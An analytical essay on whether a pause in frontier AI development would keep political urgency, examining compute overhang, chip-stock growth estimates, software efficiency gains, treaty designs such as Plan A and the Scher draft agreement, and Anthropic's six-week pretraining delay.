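# Would an AI Pause Stay Urgent? Overhang, Rivalry and Political Attention

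## The claim that a paused race stays urgent

An AI pause is a halt to making AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. Several governments could agree on one, a single government could impose one on its own industry, or a company could hold back voluntarily. The proposals have become more concrete since 2025. Late that year tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote out what such a prohibition might look like as a treaty. In March 2026 two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, introduced a bill to stop data centre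 construction. In July the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040* (2026), a year-by-year scenario, and recommended that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Supporters want a pause mainly because it would give researchers time to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and governments time to build safeguards and institutions. Here, "preparation" means all of this work.

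The worry is that the time would go to waste, because a danger that has stopped growing stops making news, and support for using the pause well then fades. Several writers voice parts of this worry. The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *AI pause*, reports often hearing the fear that if a pause comes and AI then seems to pose no dire threat, the public may turn against AI safety work altogether. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, an essay on the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, doubts that current interest in a pause shows lasting political support. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), notes that presidents change and popular support for a pause may wane.

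These writers expect urgency to fade. Urgency here means the attention, money and political will that a problem receives, and even an extremely dangerous problem can receive almost none.

One reply is that AI would not sit still while developers did. Spelled out, it has four links:

1. The overhang grows. The overhang is the gap between the most capable AI that someone could build with the chips and methods at hand and what developers have actually built.
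2. Governments suspect their rivals of working on in secret.
3. The people who make decisions notice both of these things, and keep noticing.
4. Their urgency goes into preparation.

No author appears to have set out the whole chain. Davidson describes the first two links, as does the economist Li Gan in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of a US-China pause. But both treat them as reasons a pause might break down. The writers who expect political will to hold up during a pause mostly do so for other reasons.

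The first link depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the best methods turn it into capability. Effective compute determines what a developer could build. Suppose that during a pause the world's stock of AI chips grows fourfold and researchers find methods that need half as much computing power for the same result. Effective compute then rises eightfold, while the best existing model has not improved. The overhang is the capability that developers could build but haven't, as distinct from the unused abilities of existing models.

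### A technology that does lie dormant

Some moratoria cover a technology that hardly advances and that hardly anyone uses while the ban lasts. One example is mining in Antarctica, where the Madrid Protocol of 1991, an environmental agreement under the Antarctic Treaty, prohibits all mineral resource activity except scientific research. Nobody had mined the continent commercially before the ban, and nobody has since. In 1988 governments negotiated a convention to regulate future mines, but Australia and France refused to sign it and pressed for a prohibition. Drilling and mining methods have improved elsewhere since then, particularly in deep water. But ice, distance and cost have kept any company from getting close to operating an Antarctic mine, so a state that obeys the ban loses very little by waiting.

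The ban on Antarctic mining has drawn little political attention. Treaty members reaffirm it at their meetings, and articles occasionally appear about 2048, when any member with voting rights can first request a review conference. It is hard to think of an election or summit where the ban was a leading issue. One of the few times it drew wider interest was in 2024, when a British House of Commons committee heard evidence that Russian seismic surveys in the Weddell Sea, which Russia described as scientific, might be a search for oil.

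That episode gives the second link a little support, since suspicion of a rival brought the ban back into the news even though no overhang was growing. But it is a single case, and the interest soon passed. More importantly, a ban on Antarctic mining differs from an AI pause in that it can work even if people ignore it. Nobody has to spend the decades before 2048 working out how to mine safely, whereas an AI pause meant for preparation needs people to stay interested for as long as the work takes.

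### What each kind of pause halts

How far AI would go dormant depends on what exactly stops. "Pause" covers at least four quite different things.

| Kind of pause | What it halts | What it leaves running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company delays a training run | That run, for a set time | The company's other research, all its rivals, chip production |
| A national limit on training or research | Whatever the law names; under the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, new data centres | Existing data centres, most software research, development abroad |
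| Plan A of the AI Futures Project | Frontier development beyond the level of top human experts, from 2035 to 2040 | Chip building, heavy use of AI, safety research, open publication of methods |
| The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, research towards superintelligence, large chip clusters outside monitored sites | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI, monitored chip production |

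A company's delay is the lightest of these. For example, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) describes Anthropic postponing one pretraining run (the long first stage of training a model) by six weeks, which doesn't stop research and development or bind anyone else.

A national limit can be much stricter and still not restrict other countries. Leicht expects the data-centre bill to crash the AI market and so pause the progress that the market funds, after which compute, money and talent would regroup in another country. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants a broader halt to AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations. If those failed and China seemed set on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.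 By most accounts, the time available is short. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

*AI 2040* recommends a scenario called Plan A. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development of frontier AI (the most capable general systems at a given time) in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. The plan contains more than one stop, so critics who discuss "the pause" may have different years in mind. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the world first suspends all new training runs while negotiators settle the rules. Training resumes in the early 2030s, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing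 Plan A* describes a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together until the longer pause. Davidson dates the restraint on software from about 2030.

It would be strange to call AI dormant under Plan A, because ordinary life would be changing faster than it ever has, even though frontier models would have stopped improving. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says the economy would roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

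The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes furthest. It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly below the level of models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring. Further training of models that predate the agreement may use at most 10^23. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be at a declared site that inspectors can visit. The draft also restricts research into better AI methods. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they argue that capability depends on both compute and methods, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. They would keep all these restrictions in place for decades if necessary.

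Even this agreement lets factories keep making AI chips, as long as inspectors can track them. The paper also considers a stricter version, in which countries would decommission their chips and the supply chain behind them. A country that broke that agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give everyone else far longer to react. The paper proposes the more permissive version to keep the benefits of existing AI.

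### Where each link can break

The first link depends on how the pause is designed. Leicht argues that there is little or no compute overhang today, because new techniques have tended to arrive about as soon as the hardware could support them. If that is right, nearly all of the overhang that is supposed to keep people worried would have to build up during the pause. It would under Plan A, where Davidson expects compute to grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033. A single company's pause has the same effect on a smaller scale. In the *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) model, a lab that pauses resumes with more compute than it had, and then passes the later milestones faster than it would have at full speed.

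But governments could choose otherwise. Davidson himself suggests banning the building of new compute and chip factories and letting software advance slowly. A pause that combined his hardware ban with the research limits of Scher and colleagues would be much closer to the Antarctic case, with almost no overhang. This is a problem for the reply, because the measures that make a pause safer also remove one reason to expect people to stay alarmed.

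Suspicion may also fade under an agreed pause. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they warn that this could undermine the whole agreement. Verification, meaning inspection and monitoring of compliance, is intended to reduce this suspicion. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project running on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Officials who believed those figures might worry less about their rivals even as the permitted chip stock grew. A purely national pause gives less cause for suspicion because the rival is working openly, and the fear is of falling behind.

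The third link could fail even if the first two hold. An overhang consists of systems that nobody has built, so there are no launches, accidents or layoffs to report. Specialists can estimate it from chip counts and published methods, but voters have no reason to think about it. Evidence of a rival's hidden work may well stay inside intelligence agencies. AI could be constantly in the news under Plan A because of what the plan implies for jobs, but the attention might go almost entirely to incomes rather than alignment.

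Some people expect a pause to raise urgency. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expects much more political will, and many more people working on the problems, during a short pause. It also lists as an open question how a longer halt could withstand changes in domestic politics. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky thought a moratorium would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first and nothing slowed progress in hardware or algorithms, because it would signal to other countries how serious the threat was. He said he had very low confidence in this. Grace argues that people who dislike AI feel powerless, and that they would become more active once they saw institutions change its course. One commenter on Grace's post said that some Covid measures became unpopular and that their opponents have since had years to organise.

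These arguments concern how the act of pausing affects people. None of them depends on a growing overhang, and they are most plausible near the start, when the decision is fresh. The reply about overhang and rivalry has to hold later, in the third or eighth year, and there is little support for it at that stage.

The fourth link in the argument is that attention, if it holds, pays for preparation. This link seems to me the one that the sources support least, since those that describe an alarmed government mostly describe one that wants to start building again. Davidson reasons that if a single secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, a government that fears such a project is tempted to go first. In Gan's model, a government that discovers a secret advance in time restarts development whenever recovering its position is worth the added cost and risk. That result follows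 from payoffs that Gan assumes, and real leaders may weigh things differently. But the threat to restart helps deter cheating in the model, so a government cannot simply renounce it. Scher and colleagues, who want the halt to last, concede that leaders may one day weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of tearing up the agreement and building it themselves.

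## Chips and data centres during a pause

A limit on training does not stop chip factories, and the overhang grows for as long as they keep shipping. How fast it grows depends on the computing power of the chips sold each quarter and on the installed stock, which is everything sold so far minus whatever has worn out. Even if sales stopped growing on the day a pause began, the stock would still rise for years.

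### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold per quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate that doubles sales every nine months. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

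The stock has lately grown at about the same pace as sales, by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In an earlier estimate, from January 2026, Epoch AI found that the stock had grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025.

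These figures are estimates, because chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the revenue from AI computing that the company reports each quarter, splits it among chip models using management's remarks to investors, and divides by an estimated price for each model. For Google's chips, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and for Huawei's it relies on outside analysts. It then converts every chip into H100 equivalents based on its rated operations per second.

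Most of the resulting ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database span about a factor of two. The one available check is a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The database also counts chips that are still waiting to be installed and does not subtract retired ones. Errors like these affect the estimated size of the stock much more than its growth rate, which is what matters for a pause.

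### One, two and five years of new chips

Suppose larger training runs stop today and chip sales then follow one of three paths: they keep doubling every nine months, speed up to doubling every six months (still slower than in 2023), or freeze at their present level. Cumulative sales rose from about 16 million to about 20 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, so sales frozen at that rate would add about 16 million a year to a stock of 20 million.

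The table shows how many times more computing power would be available at the end of the pause. For comparison, Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The months in brackets show how long that trend would take to produce the same increase.

| Chip sales during the pause | One year | Two years | Five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
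| Double every six months | 4× (10 months) | 16× (21 months) | about 1,000× (52 months) |
| Double every nine months | 2.5× (7 months) | 6.3× (14 months) | about 100× (34 months) |
| Stay flat | 1.8× (4 months) | 2.6× (7 months) | 5× (12 months) |

The top row is somewhat too high for the stock. Because the stock would start from years of slower growth, it would reach perhaps 600 times its present size after five years. The bottom row does not account for chips that wear out.

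The first training run after the pause would be larger than the last run before it by these same factors, if it used the same share of the world's chips for the same length of time. After a one-year pause at the current rate of growth, it would be 2.5 times as large. Developers took a step of that size about every seven months before the pause, so the new model would probably be better without being a shock. After five years, the run would be 100 times as large, which is nearly three years of the earlier trend in one step. If chip sales stayed flat, the step after a five-year pause would equal only about one year of that trend.

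In every cell of the table, the stored-up growth makes up for only part of the time lost. Training runs have grown faster than the chip stock because leading developers have used a rising share of the chips and trained for longer. A developer that came out of a pause with the same share as before would therefore be behind where it would have been without the pause. It could try to take a larger share, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, but it could also do that without a pause. Where a run has to fit inside one data centre, the size of the largest site may matter more than the world total. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

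Reaching the hundredfold figure would also take a great deal of money. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips provide about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. At that rate, spending would have to almost double every year for sales to grow 2.5-fold annually. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1% of world output. After five years of near-doubling, it would be about a quarter of today's world output. The six-month path requires fourfold annual growth, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

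Forecasts of actual construction are far more modest. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects about $10.3 trillion of investment in US data centres between 2025 and 2032. Relative to the economy, that is more than the country invested in canals, railways or electrification during their booms. But it averages $1.3 trillion a year, and five large American companies already expect to spend over $800 billion in 2026, so spending looks closer to levelling off than to doubling repeatedly. If world spending stayed flat, better chips for the same money would still make the stock of computing power about nine times larger after five years.

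In an economy like today's, a five-year pause would probably multiply the available hardware by roughly five to twenty. A hundredfold increase fits better with the much faster economic growth of Plan A.

### Would anyone keep buying the chips?

All three paths require someone to keep buying chips, and opponents of the overhang argument have questioned whether that would happen. Frontier developers create much of the demand for everything AI progress needs, including chip research, new factories, data centres and people entering the field. If those developers are barred from training larger models, they order fewer chips, and chipmakers invest less in the next generation. Much of this work also has to happen in sequence, so a developer cannot make up for five years of missing factories with a burst of spending in the sixth. On this view, the overhang is a side effect of a pause, and showing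 that it outweighs the delay itself would take strong evidence.

People who made this argument in 2023 pointed to the shortage of AI chips at the time. They reasoned that manufacturers too cautious to meet demand during a boom would surely be more cautious after losing their best customers. But the shortage may instead have arisen because chip factories take years to build and Nvidia, with few competitors, had little reason to greatly increase supply. A manufacturer with a long waiting list can lose some customers and still sell every chip it makes.

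Another reply was that chips have other uses. In 2023 the usual example was video games, which drove sales of graphics chips long before AI did. That example is weaker now because data centres have brought in more than 80% of Nvidia's revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Other kinds of AI are a better example. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Likely uses of the rest include work by smaller developers, companies running models that anyone can download, and systems that choose which posts and adverts people see.

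The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is rising, however. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock grew threefold in 2025. A simple projection by Epoch AI starts with two leading developers using a fifth of the world's chips between them. If those growth rates continue, the two use about 80% within five years. A pause in the early 2030s could therefore reduce chip sales more than a pause now would.

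The most convincing reply is that developers also need chips to serve customers of their existing models, and a pause on training would leave those customers in place. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for the text that models process and produce appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% that year. With demand this high, developers would immediately use chips freed from training to serve customers.

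Newer chips are also especially good at running AI agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. This improvement gives companies a reason to keep replacing old chips, but it also means they need fewer chips for the same amount of work. Demand may not keep rising for five years if models stop improving, because a good part of its recent growth came from each new model doing jobs that its predecessor could not.

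The stock of chips and data centres would keep growing for a while in any case, because companies have already committed to new supply. A company with a half-built data centre will usually finish it and fill it. But the money behind later projects looks less secure than it did a few years ago. Van Nieuwerburgh shows that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026, for the first time. More of the money now comes from leases, joint ventures and private lenders, who bear the risk that a few large tenants stop paying or that the chips go out of date. Lenders who had counted on ever more capable models could withdraw from new projects within weeks of a pause.

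This suggests that chip sales would keep rising for a year or two after a pause began and then level off, unless wide use of existing AI drove further growth. The demand objection is a good reason not to project the boom's growth rate through a long pause, but the overhang could keep growing, because even flat sales add to the stock of chips.

### Does capability jump back to trend?

A larger stock of chips leads to a more capable model only if somebody can use the chips well straight away. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, compares two simple models of progress after a pause. In the first, the capability that developers could reach keeps rising during the pause, and they quickly catch up to it once they restart. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause leaves capability permanently three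 years behind where it would have been. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between, and nobody knows where.

One way to judge this is to ask how good a model built in 2018 with GPT-4's training budget would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, a shortage of computing power was holding AI back, and extra chips would quickly make AI more capable. If it would have been much worse, the methods and experience developers gained in the meantime mattered more.

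Stein-Perlman also asks how well a training run of 10^28 operations would go if somebody attempted it immediately. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5×10^26 operations, so a run of 10^28 would be 20 times larger. At the present rate of growth, the chip stock multiplies by 20 in a little over three years. Estimating the overhang from a three-year pause therefore requires answering roughly the same question.

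Progress might not fully return to trend after a pause. A training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the same team had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investors, skilled staff and useful data, and they speed up research. A pause would weaken all of these benefits, though much less if existing models remained in heavy use. After a five-year pause, a developer with a hundred times the hardware would probably train a few models of intermediate size before committing to the largest one its hardware could support. The jump would then take many months, and outsiders might anticipate it.

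How a pause ends matters as much as how long it lasts. AI Impacts treats overhang as harmless while a limit on training holds, because what developers could do without the limit makes no difference. The overhang turns into sudden progress only if somebody evades the limit or it ends all at once, perhaps because the law expires, a court strikes it down or news arrives of a rival's breakthrough. If the limit rises in steps, as in Plan A, the delayed progress happens gradually. The claim that a growing overhang keeps people alarmed therefore assumes that they doubt the pause will last.

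History offers little guidance. Stein-Perlman doubted that a good precedent existed, and a colleague searched for one in several hundred graphs from two collections of data on technologies. One collection had 135 entries, mostly on costs and output, and the other had 21 case studies of possible sudden jumps. The researcher looked for cases where a steady trend stopped and rapid growth then brought the technology back towards it. These counted as overhang only if something outside the technology had caused the stop and better inputs had driven the recovery. The researcher also considered technologies that a government had banned and later allowed again.

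No case passed without qualification, but the land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engines kept improving during the gap because air forces wanted jets. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and two years of very rapid progress followed, but the record never quite returned to its old trend.

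Graphs for optical cables and particle accelerators showed a pause and then a surge, but this was because engineers ran into technical limits and then found new designs. Nothing outside the technology had held it back. The researcher found no usable data on costs for alcohol under US Prohibition, and consumption was lower after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden surge in cheap alcohol. Readers later proposed the US Navy between the world wars as another partial case. Its tonnage figures show a pause and a surge, but they proved too unreliable to settle anything, and the surge came with a war.

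The researcher concluded that overhang is possible but should not be expected by default, and that AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or slower. This was partly because of the demand argument again, and partly because bans seldom end completely. When biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on experiments with recombinant DNA (genes spliced together from different organisms), strict guidelines replaced it, and the rules have remained tighter than before 1974.

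In a comment on the search at AI Impacts, a reader objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend on computing power, which will get cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. The land speed record supports this objection, since it is the only case in which the main input had a large market of its own and also the only one with something like a catch-up. AI falls somewhere between that record and the ordinary cases, because its chips have many buyers besides frontier developers, but nearly all of those buyers want them for AI of some sort. The lack of precedents is weak evidence against overhang, because few of the technologies in the search had stopped for outside reasons while their most important input improved rapidly, so overhang had few chances to appear.

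### When a treaty limits the chips themselves

A treaty can restrict training, the supply of chips, or both. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes tools of each kind. Hardware could block training runs above a set size, and inspectors could track chips from factory to data centre. Governments could also cap production or set export quotas. The paper calls for using all of these together, comparing them to the legs of a tripod that falls over if one is missing.

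The size of the overhang depends on the cap on chip production. If a rule limits only the size of training runs, production could follow any of the three paths above. A quota at today's level of sales would produce the flat path, with about five times the hardware after five years, or less once old chips wear out. A quota that allows only replacements would keep the stock constant. If production stopped, the stock would shrink as chips wore out. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years, so most of today's chips would be gone by the end of a six-year ban. AI Impacts similarly argues that a policy that makes computing power more expensive creates no overhang.

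Freezing the stock of chips would still leave some danger, since one developer could gather chips that others now use. But the danger would then grow only through better methods, not through more hardware. Factories would also need time to expand after the treaty ended, which rules out the hundredfold jump that makes a long pause on training look frightening.

A cap on chips would still attract attention, but from different people. More than half of the world's AI chips serve someone other than the leading developers, so a quota would raise costs for many businesses unconnected to frontier AI. Those businesses, along with the owners of half-finished data centres and their lenders, would notice the shortage every month, and most would want the quota lifted.

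## Software progress and unused abilities of existing models

Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of capability, because they find better network designs, training procedures and data. Growth in effective compute is the growth in chips multiplied by these gains. The world's chip stock has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, so if new methods get the same result with a third of the compute after a year, effective compute grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold in that year. Methods spread more easily than chips, since anyone who learns of one can use it without building a factory.

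### How fast methods improve

Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a 2.7-fold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly gain of 6.4-fold to 1.8-fold.

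Several newer estimates fall within that range. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates progress of about 3.5-fold a year, based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. This figure includes gains from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and work through problems. But the paper's estimate of how much compute contributes on its own is based on only two families of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies newer models that match an older one with less compute, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the result as about sixfold a year.

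*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest estimate, about 60-fold a year. For each score on an index of AI capability, it finds the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a trend to them. The 60-fold figure is an average of these trends, weighted by the author's judgement.

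That estimate is about catching up with abilities that some model already has, which is easier than going beyond them because, for example, a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds the largest gains below the frontier, where the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. At the frontier, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the same period, while improvements shared across the industry made it only 7.5 times more efficient. Developers' own methods also made the most efficient developers up to 61 times as efficient as the least.

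The overhang consists of systems more capable than any that exist, so its size depends on progress at the frontier. The catch-up rate affects how many companies and governments could match today's best models. A pause could therefore make existing capabilities much cheaper to reproduce while adding far less to the overhang.

All of these numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly gain at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. Most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

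The previous section estimated that a five-year pause would multiply the available hardware by roughly five to twenty. The table combines that range with three rates of improvement in methods. Before a pause, the compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. The figures in brackets convert each result into years of growth at that pre-pause rate.

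| Methods during a five-year pause | Hardware grows 5× | Hardware grows 20× |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not improve | 5× (0.6 years) | 20× (1.1 years) |
| Improve 1.5-fold a year | 38× (1.3 years) | 150× (1.9 years) |
| Improve threefold a year | 1,200× (2.6 years) | 4,900× (3.1 years) |

In the bottom row, methods contribute a factor of 243, far more than the chips do. So whether the overhang becomes alarming during a long pause depends mostly on whether research continues at the same pace.

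### Would research keep its pace?

Past software progress came while the resources behind it were growing quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites figures showing that the number of people working at AI labs has risen by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT's release. Researchers have also had more chips to experiment with each year. In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

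The most detailed evidence that progress depends on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small language model, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

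They then trained models of different sizes using two designs: the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, and the trend implied about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. Measured logarithmically, 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results for large models are extrapolations.

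If they are right, the usual rates overstate how much a pause would add to the overhang. Part of the measured progress came from using one invention, the transformer, at ever larger scales, and that part counts as progress only in comparison with LSTMs. Developers already use transformers, so efficiency would improve during a pause only through new inventions.

Researchers limited to small runs could also underestimate a new invention. A method might look eight times better in small runs and turn out to be 77 times better once large runs resume. But many ideas work well in small experiments and then disappoint at scale, according to people in the industry cited by Scher (2026) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. After several years without large runs, developers would have a long list of promising methods and little idea which ones worked at scale, and outsiders would know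 even less about the size of the overhang.

Small-scale research can still achieve a lot. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent models from 2024. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 operations in total. The draft treaty that Scher wrote with colleagues allows training runs of that size without approval, and owners would only have to declare clusters at least twice as large. Limits on chips and training would therefore leave much of this work unrestricted.

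Researchers would also adapt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training compute keeps growing, so capability eventually stops rising after compute stops growing. But it adds that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. If better data explains most past progress, much of the work on data could also continue, because existing models can already filter and write training data.

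Existing models can help with AI research. In 2026, METR, a group that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Researchers could keep using those AI assistants if training new models were banned. However, Anthropic also gained better assistants and more chips during that year, so it is hard to say how much of the speed-up would last under a ban.

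Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much a shortage of compute limits their research. If a pause stopped only large training runs, methods would probably keep improving, but more slowly than threefold a year. The middle row of the table is a reasonable guess for that case.

### What existing models could already do

Existing models can also become more useful without further training. A company can connect a model to its records, let it run and correct its own code, or split a job among many copies. Users can write better instructions. Developers can let a model use more computation on each answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits this technique, among others, with improving models after training. Unused capability is everything that existing models can do, or could do with such help, that people do not yet use them for.

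The phrase "capability overhang" is confusing because some people use it for the unused capability of existing models, while others mean the more capable systems that developers could build but have not. AI Impacts noted that even "overhang" on its own has many meanings. People can draw on unused capability throughout a training pause, but developers can't build the more capable systems until they resume training.

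A pause might even speed this up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring AI companies to spend all their compute on running models for customers, as one possible way to enforce a temporary pause. Using AI would also get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to run a model of a given ability about threefold a year. Some of that gain comes from newly trained small models, so that part would continue only if the pause allowed companies to train them.

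New uses of existing models matter for urgency because people notice them. It would make the news if an office replaced half its staff with a two-year-old model, or if criminals found a better way to direct an old model and used it in a cyberattack. Such cases would remind people that AI is powerful, and might show that a model everyone thought safe becomes dangerous with the right tools. But they would not show how capable the next generation of models might be. Unused capability also runs out eventually if nobody trains better models, though this could take many years with a technology this general.

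### Anthropic's six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recent, very limited pause. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei leads, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that it might extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January.

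EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its other research and development but moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and monitoring. It planned to move more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one model and would use the time and chips for post-training, as it might have done anyway.

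Lifland reports that, in modelling by the AI Futures Project, a six-week delay by Anthropic sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the team thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Development would therefore make up well over 90% of the lost time. Research continues during the delay, so the January run can use what the company learns. This is a small-scale example of the overhang argument, but development would probably make up a much smaller share of a five-year pause. Six weeks is too short for Anthropic to lose many customers, investors or staff, and its competitors keep training throughout.

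Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since Anthropic could lose ground to its competitors with hardly any change in when somebody builds dangerous AI.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that improves the capabilities of later models, but may use it for safety research. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) made separate estimates with the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

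| Measure | AI Futures Project's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimates for superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

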